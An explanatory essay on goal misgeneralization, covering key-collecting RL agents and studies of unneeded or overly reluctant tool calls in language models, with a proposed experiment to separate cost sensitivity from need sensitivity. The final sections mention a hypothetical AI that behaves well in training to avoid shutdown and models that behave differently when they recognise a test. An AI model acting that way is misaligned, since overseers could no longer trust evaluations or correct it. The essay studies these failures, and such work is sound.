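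Other agents do plan internally, so the Craftax result may not carry over to every agent that gathers resources. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When the researchers altered the agent's internal representations of its plans, it formed and carried out worse plans. In such an agent, an experimenter could erase the planned visit to the door and see whether the visit to the key disappears too. Whether or not an agent plans, the convincing evidence comes from changing its network and watching what it does.

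### Whether a key collector has a goal

People disagree about whether the word "goal" fits any of this behaviour. One reader of Barnett's 2019 post doubted that key collecting alone would show mesa-optimization, an internal search for ways to achieve an objective, but added that there was room for philosophical disagreement. Another reader asked why it mattered whether the agent was searching internally. On this view, the danger is that an agent's abilities carry over to new situations while its objective doesn't, and demonstrating this is useful however the network works.

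Langosco and colleagues agree with the second reader about how to use the word "goal". They apply it to behaviour that looks like optimization, whether or not the network searches internally. This usage is practical because "it collects keys" predicts what the agent will do in a new maze better than a list of its past moves does.

The case against saying that an agent "wants coal" is that the description can suggest more than the evidence supports. The CoinRun agent seemed to want to reach the end of the level until the permeable wall showed that "move right" was a better description. The agents that seemed to prefer yellow gems had often learned to respond to one colour channel. An agent with reflexes like those in the Craftax agent would also seem to want coal in ordinary play, even if it couldn't find a new way to get it.

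An experimenter can test that ability. Suppose the mouse has learned that stepping on a plate opens a gate to some cheese, and has never found keys behind a gate. The experimenter then puts useless keys behind one. If the mouse steps on the plate to reach them, it is using a skill it learned for cheese to get keys, which gives some support to calling keys its goal. If it takes every useless key in the open but ignores the plate, it still has a standing drive to collect keys, but calling keys its goal would suggest a flexibility it hasn't shown.

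## Apply the design to language models that call tools

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten example dialogues, in which the computer asks for the value of each unknown in an expression and then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but asked redundant questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked the user, "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once it knew all the variables.

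Gopher was prompted rather than trained with reinforcement learning, but the examples in its prompt had the same gap as the baseline agent's mazes, because asking a question helped in all of them. The obvious remedy is to add examples in which asking doesn't help. The same issue arises on a larger scale in recent language models, many of which learn to call tools through reinforcement learning.

A model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format. Software carries out the request, such as a web search, and adds the result to the text the model reads. The search itself earns no reward, so it counts as a resource. Its usefulness is how much it raises the chance of a correct answer.

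### Training on a mixture of factual and maths questions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the remedy in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 factual questions suited to web search and 500 maths problems suited to running Python code. The model made eight attempts at each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, with no penalty for calling tools.

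Training raised accuracy on new factual questions from 25.4% to 55.2%. On new maths problems from the training source, where searching doesn't help, the model searched 2.4% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, it searched 0.1% of the time.

That result may not show need-sensitive acquisition. The model had searched on only 0.4% of the harder maths problems before training, so the mixture had almost no unneeded searches to remove. Yang and colleagues also didn't train a model on factual questions alone, so we can't tell whether including the maths problems kept unneeded searches rare. The model could also decide whether to search from the subject of the question, following the rule "search for facts but not for sums" without checking whether it already knew the fact. A stricter mixture would include factual questions that the model can answer from memory.

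The main experiment resembles the green lamp that always matched the locks. In separate training runs, Yang and colleagues attached a tag to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. One tag imitated a source label from a web index. When they later put this tag on maths problems, the model searched on 22.6% of the harder ones, up from 2.7% without it, and on 40.1% of GSM8K problems, up from 0.9%.

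Accuracy on the harder problems barely changed, at 53.4% with the tag and 54.0% without it. A model can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a reward for correct answers would do little to discourage these searches even if tagged maths problems appeared in training. Similarly, picking up a useless key on the shortest path doesn't reduce the mouse's reward.

Another tag meant that the model should put its final answer between two markers. Yang and colleagues varied how reliably this tag appeared with factual questions.

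| Share of tagged training questions that were factual | Increase in searches on the harder maths problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 percentage points |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

This is good evidence that breaking the link between a cue and need can stop a model from relying on the cue. However, each row comes from a single training run, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may occur elsewhere in a repeat.

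Yang and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.5 for every call that a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified as unnecessary. Searches on tagged maths problems fell to 0.3% or less. The penalty may be a good fix, but like a penalty on useless keys alone, it doesn't show whether varying the need for a tool would have been enough by itself. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on maths, so it's unclear whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

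### Charging for every call

A simpler approach is to charge for every call, needed or not. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of calls, $m$, grows. In the PPO version of their method, OTC, the factor is

$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right),$$

where $c$ is 4 in the search experiments. A correct answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one and 0.71 with two. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few searches the model made.

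Suppose the model would answer a question correctly 60% of the time without searching. One search is then worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 0.6/0.87, or about 69%. A penalty per call can therefore teach the model to search only where searching helps, which gets the most reward if the model can tell where that is. The penalty can also teach the model to search less on every question, since a model that can't tell where searching helps may still get more reward that way.

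The GRPO version depends more directly on whether calls are needed. It records the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer to the same question. A correct answer with one search earns the full reward if that minimum is one, but 0.87 if it is zero.

The table compares the PPO version with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only correct answers. Most questions in Natural Questions call for a single fact, while those in 2Wiki require the model to combine several. The models did not train on 2Wiki.

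| Model size and training | Searches, Natural Questions | Accuracy | Searches, 2Wiki | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Search-R1 | 1.74 | 40.3% | 1.68 | 25.8% |
| 3 billion parameters, OTC | 1.01 | 35.5% | 1.05 | 23.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, Search-R1 | 3.28 | 44.9% | 4.12 | 32.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, OTC | 1.04 | 44.6% | 1.87 | 36.3% |

The smaller model seems to have learned to search less regardless of the question. Across seven sets of questions, it averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches, whether the questions needed one fact or several, and its accuracy fell on six of the seven. The larger model still searched twice on many 2Wiki questions and lost almost no accuracy on Natural Questions. This is closer to searching only when needed, although these averages don't show whether it skipped searches on the questions it could answer alone. Wang and colleagues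 also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, so the penalty on tool calls may not explain the whole reduction.

*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested OTC on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy, including one drop of 14.2%. The OTC code was not public, so the implementation tested may differ from the original.

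A large fall in tool calls does not by itself show good judgement. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that uses tools to examine images went from about 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning. The paper interprets this as the model becoming selective, but dropping calls at random would have lowered the average just as much. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall in tool calls from 98% to 2% with a method that optimizes accuracy and economy separately. Raising the weight on economy from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks listed, including from 91.1% to 87.4% on V\*Bench.

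### Withholding the right tool

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) varied whether a tool call could help and did not penalize calls. It trained models on written examples of good responses rather than through the trial-and-error reinforcement learning described so far.

They began with questions that require a tool and used a language model to write two altered versions of each. In one version, the user leaves out a detail that the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. In the other, the tool can't answer the question, so the model should say that it can't help. For instance, a user might ask for grades when the model can only access student records that don't include them. The tool is then like a key in the maze that fits no lock. None of the questions correspond to a mouse that already has enough keys, because the model can never answer from memory.

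Ross and colleagues compared three ways of training models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The first used ordinary examples of tool use, and the second added the new examples. The third followed ordinary training with preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same question. The last two columns come from a separate benchmark.

| Model and training | Calls a tool when none is available | Makes the right call when one is needed | Avoids an irrelevant tool |
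|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4 billion, new examples | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4 billion, preferences | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8 billion, new examples | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8 billion, preferences | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Adding the new examples made both models worse at calling tools when they should. Ross and colleagues say the smaller model became too conservative. Preference training mostly avoided this decline, and the larger model showed none. The preference data also included many pairs that contrasted a correct call with a faulty one, so the improvement may come as much from those pairs as from the training method.

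In another attempt, they paired tools at random with unrelated requests, which also made the smaller model too reluctant to call tools. Varying whether tools are needed can therefore make a model generally reluctant to call them as well.

### A two-by-two test

An experimenter could vary how much a search helps independently of the penalty for searching, to test whether a model has learned to search less in general or only when searching doesn't help. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. On one set of questions, searching raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80%. On the other, the model is right 95% of the time with or without a search. The prompt states the penalty for a search, which is either 0.05 or 0.4. Before the penalty, searching adds 0.6 to the expected reward on the first set and nothing on the second, so it is worthwhile at either penalty on the first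 set and at neither on the second.

Three copies of the same model receive different training:

- The first trains on questions that nearly all need a search, and searches are free.
- The second trains on the same questions, but the prompt states a price that varies from question to question and the reward deducts it. Some prices are above 0.6.
- The third pays prices in the same way, but only half of its questions need a search.

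The second and third copies differ only in whether need varied, so comparing them isolates the effect of varying need. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the pattern expected from each kind of training.

| Training | Needed, cheap | Needed, costly | Unneeded, cheap | Unneeded, costly | Effect of need | Effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always needed, free | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 5 points | 0 points |
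| Nearly always needed, priced | 95% | 60% | 90% | 55% | 5 points | 35 points |
| Need varied, priced | 95% | 85% | 5% | 5% | 85 points | 5 points |

The last two columns give average differences in search rate, calculated as for the lamp and the locks.

The second copy has learned to respond to the price. It makes unneeded searches when the price is low and skips some needed ones when the price is high. An experimenter who tested it only at the high price, on questions that don't need a search, would see searches fall from 90% to 55% and might conclude that its judgement had improved.

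A fourth copy could train on tasks that vary in their need for search, with no penalty for searching, as Yang's model did. An unneeded search then lowers its reward only if the result leads it to a wrong answer, so it may keep whatever habits it started with. As in the maze, the final test should include a kind of unneeded call that never occurred in training, such as a search for something the user has just said.

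### What does not carry over from the maze

A program can calculate exactly how useful a key is in a small maze by solving the maze, but it can't do the same for a search, because a search's usefulness depends on what the model already knows. *ToolVision* (2026) addresses this by sampling sixteen answers to each question with tools disabled. It leaves out questions that the model always solves alone and hard questions where tools bring no clear benefit.

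Sixteen attempts still give a rough label, because a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all sixteen right. The label can also become outdated as training improves the model, so the experimenter should measure need again before the final test. Yang and colleagues used a second model as a judge, which is quicker, but their judge decides whether a competent model would need the tool. A weaker model might still need it, and would then lose reward for a sensible call.

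The mouse's network starts from random weights, whereas a language model already has tendencies from earlier training. When Ross and colleagues gave existing models questions but no tools, Llama 3.1 8B favoured a tool call 67% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B did so 21% of the time. Existing associations also affect what a model learns next. In Yang's experiments, tags that suggested looking something up raised unneeded searches by up to 39 percentage points, while tags that suggested programming raised them by at most 3.5 points, even though both kinds of tag accompanied the same factual questions in training. Every group in a comparison should therefore start from the same saved model, and the experimenter should run the test on that model before any further training.

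A language model might also recognize that it is being tested and call fewer tools than usual. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues an unwanted goal but behaves well in training because it knows that its designers may otherwise shut it down. Yang's results show that a small piece of formatting can change how often a model calls a tool, so the layout of a test could also distort the count if similar layouts appeared in training, even if the model didn't recognize the test.

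The experimenter can check for both problems by asking the same questions in the usual test format and within an ordinary conversation or a longer piece of work. If the model calls a tool for 5% of the questions that don't need one in the test format, but for 30% in the other setting, the lower figure is a poor guide to its behavior in use. Similar figures would be reassuring, but a model that recognizes both settings as tests could still produce them.
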